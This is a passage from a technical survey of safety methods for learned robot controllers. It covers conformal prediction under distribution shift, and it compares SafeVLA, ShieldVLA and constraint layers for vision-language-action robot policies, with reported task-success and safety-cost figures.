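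The effect of changing the policy is harder to avoid. If all 99 stops began at 2 metres per second and a new policy approaches at 4, where the brake may be weaker, the old errors no longer represent the new ones. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) explains that a running controller visits different states from the policy that collected the data, even if the errors in each state still follow the same distribution. If the brake wears down, the distribution of errors in each state changes as well.

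Partial remedies exist, but they add assumptions of their own. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) weights the recorded errors, which makes the method more robust to gradual drift. To correct for a new policy, a designer would need to know how much more or less likely each record is under that policy than under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this ratio as hard to evaluate when the data have many dimensions, and instead tunes a limit on it. For instance, if no run is more than twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%.

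That method controls the average risk. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to ensure with high probability that the particular policy deployed is safe, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC* divides the states into small regions and assumes that the errors vary little within each one, much like assuming a Lipschitz constant. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) assumes that after enough errors the policy can return to a situation where its predictions are better. A legged robot that has misjudged the terrain might do this by slowing down, but a cart that has misjudged its brake may hit a wall before it can recover.

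### Robot policies pretrained on large data sets

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how developers train such a network on images and text, then on robot demonstrations, and sometimes on people's preferences between outcomes.

For the robot that later runs the model, all of this is prior knowledge. It may include that knives are sharp and vases break. But nobody can read a mass range or an error bound from the network's weights, so the designer cannot use this knowledge to calculate a tube or an invariant set.

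These models also fail often. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report that the best ones achieved less than 80% average task progress. They developed a detector that warns when a model is about to fail, using conformal prediction to balance accuracy against detection time. They tested it with three VLA models in simulation and on real robots. The designer must still find a safe way to stop the robot after a warning.

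#### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a Lagrangian method to fine-tune a VLA model with a budget for safety violations. A simulated robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. It incurred a safety cost for violations such as getting stuck in corners, knocking over fragile objects or touching dangerous equipment. The table compares the result with FLaRe, which fine-tunes a model for task performance alone.

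| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost per episode, FLaRe | Safety cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84%, although elsewhere the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on the last task as 9.0. On tasks that the robots almost never completed, the average cost was 2.2 for SafeVLA and 71.7 for FLaRe. These are large improvements, but the costs remained above zero. On the combined task, changing the colours in the scene raised SafeVLA's cost to 15.3.

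The improvement depended on which hazards the designers had included. When they trained the model in simple one-room scenes without the designed hazards, its cost on the first task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object. They present this as a demonstration and do not report the number of trials, so it provides little evidence about how often the policy fails. The robot also used a separate program to estimate the positions of objects and a conventional controller for its motors.

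#### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains the policy with a learned version of reachability analysis. A pretrained vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A second network uses these scores to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training improves only the task reward in states where a violation is estimated to be avoidable, and only safety in all other states.

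In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA had a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Tayal and Nambi count an episode as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of episodes on the combined task, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported that it completed the task in 64%. The evaluations were separate, but the difference suggests that many of SafeVLA's completed tasks included a violation.

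ShieldVLA succeeded in 32% to 68% of episodes, depending on the environment. Tayal and Nambi don't claim a formal guarantee, because the safety estimate is learned, and they name tests on physical robots as a next step. They evaluated each policy over 200 episodes. Even if none had contained a violation, they could have claimed only that fewer than 1.5% of episodes would contain one, at 95% confidence.

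### Will scale or structure make these policies safe?

The argument for scale is that nobody can list every hazard in a home, but a model trained on enough varied data may learn to avoid hazards that no designer thought of. With more data, the robot also meets fewer situations unlike anything in its training. The SafeVLA experiment with simple rooms partly supports this argument. Richer training scenes led to safer behaviour, but those scenes contained hazards that people had deliberately designed.

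In the same study, a larger model was not reliably safer. Zhang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same image-processing network, both trained only to copy demonstrations. The larger version had a higher safety cost on two of the three tasks, 17.6 against 14.6 for finding objects and 41.4 against 32.4 for the combined task. One comparison between two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

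The argument for structure is that training can make violations rarer but doesn't enforce a limit. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA's approach for this reason and adds an explicit constraint layer that checks the model's actions while the robot is running, without retraining the model. Gao and colleagues argue more broadly that reliable robots need more than better individual models because sensing, memory, control and computing also have to work together.

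A constraint layer can keep a robot arm away from an obstacle even if the VLA model's commands would have caused a collision. But the layer needs to know where the obstacle is, and on a robot with cameras it usually gets this from another pretrained network, which can miss the obstacle. Explicit constraints therefore seem the better way to enforce limits that people can write down, and larger models may help most with recognising the objects those limits apply to.
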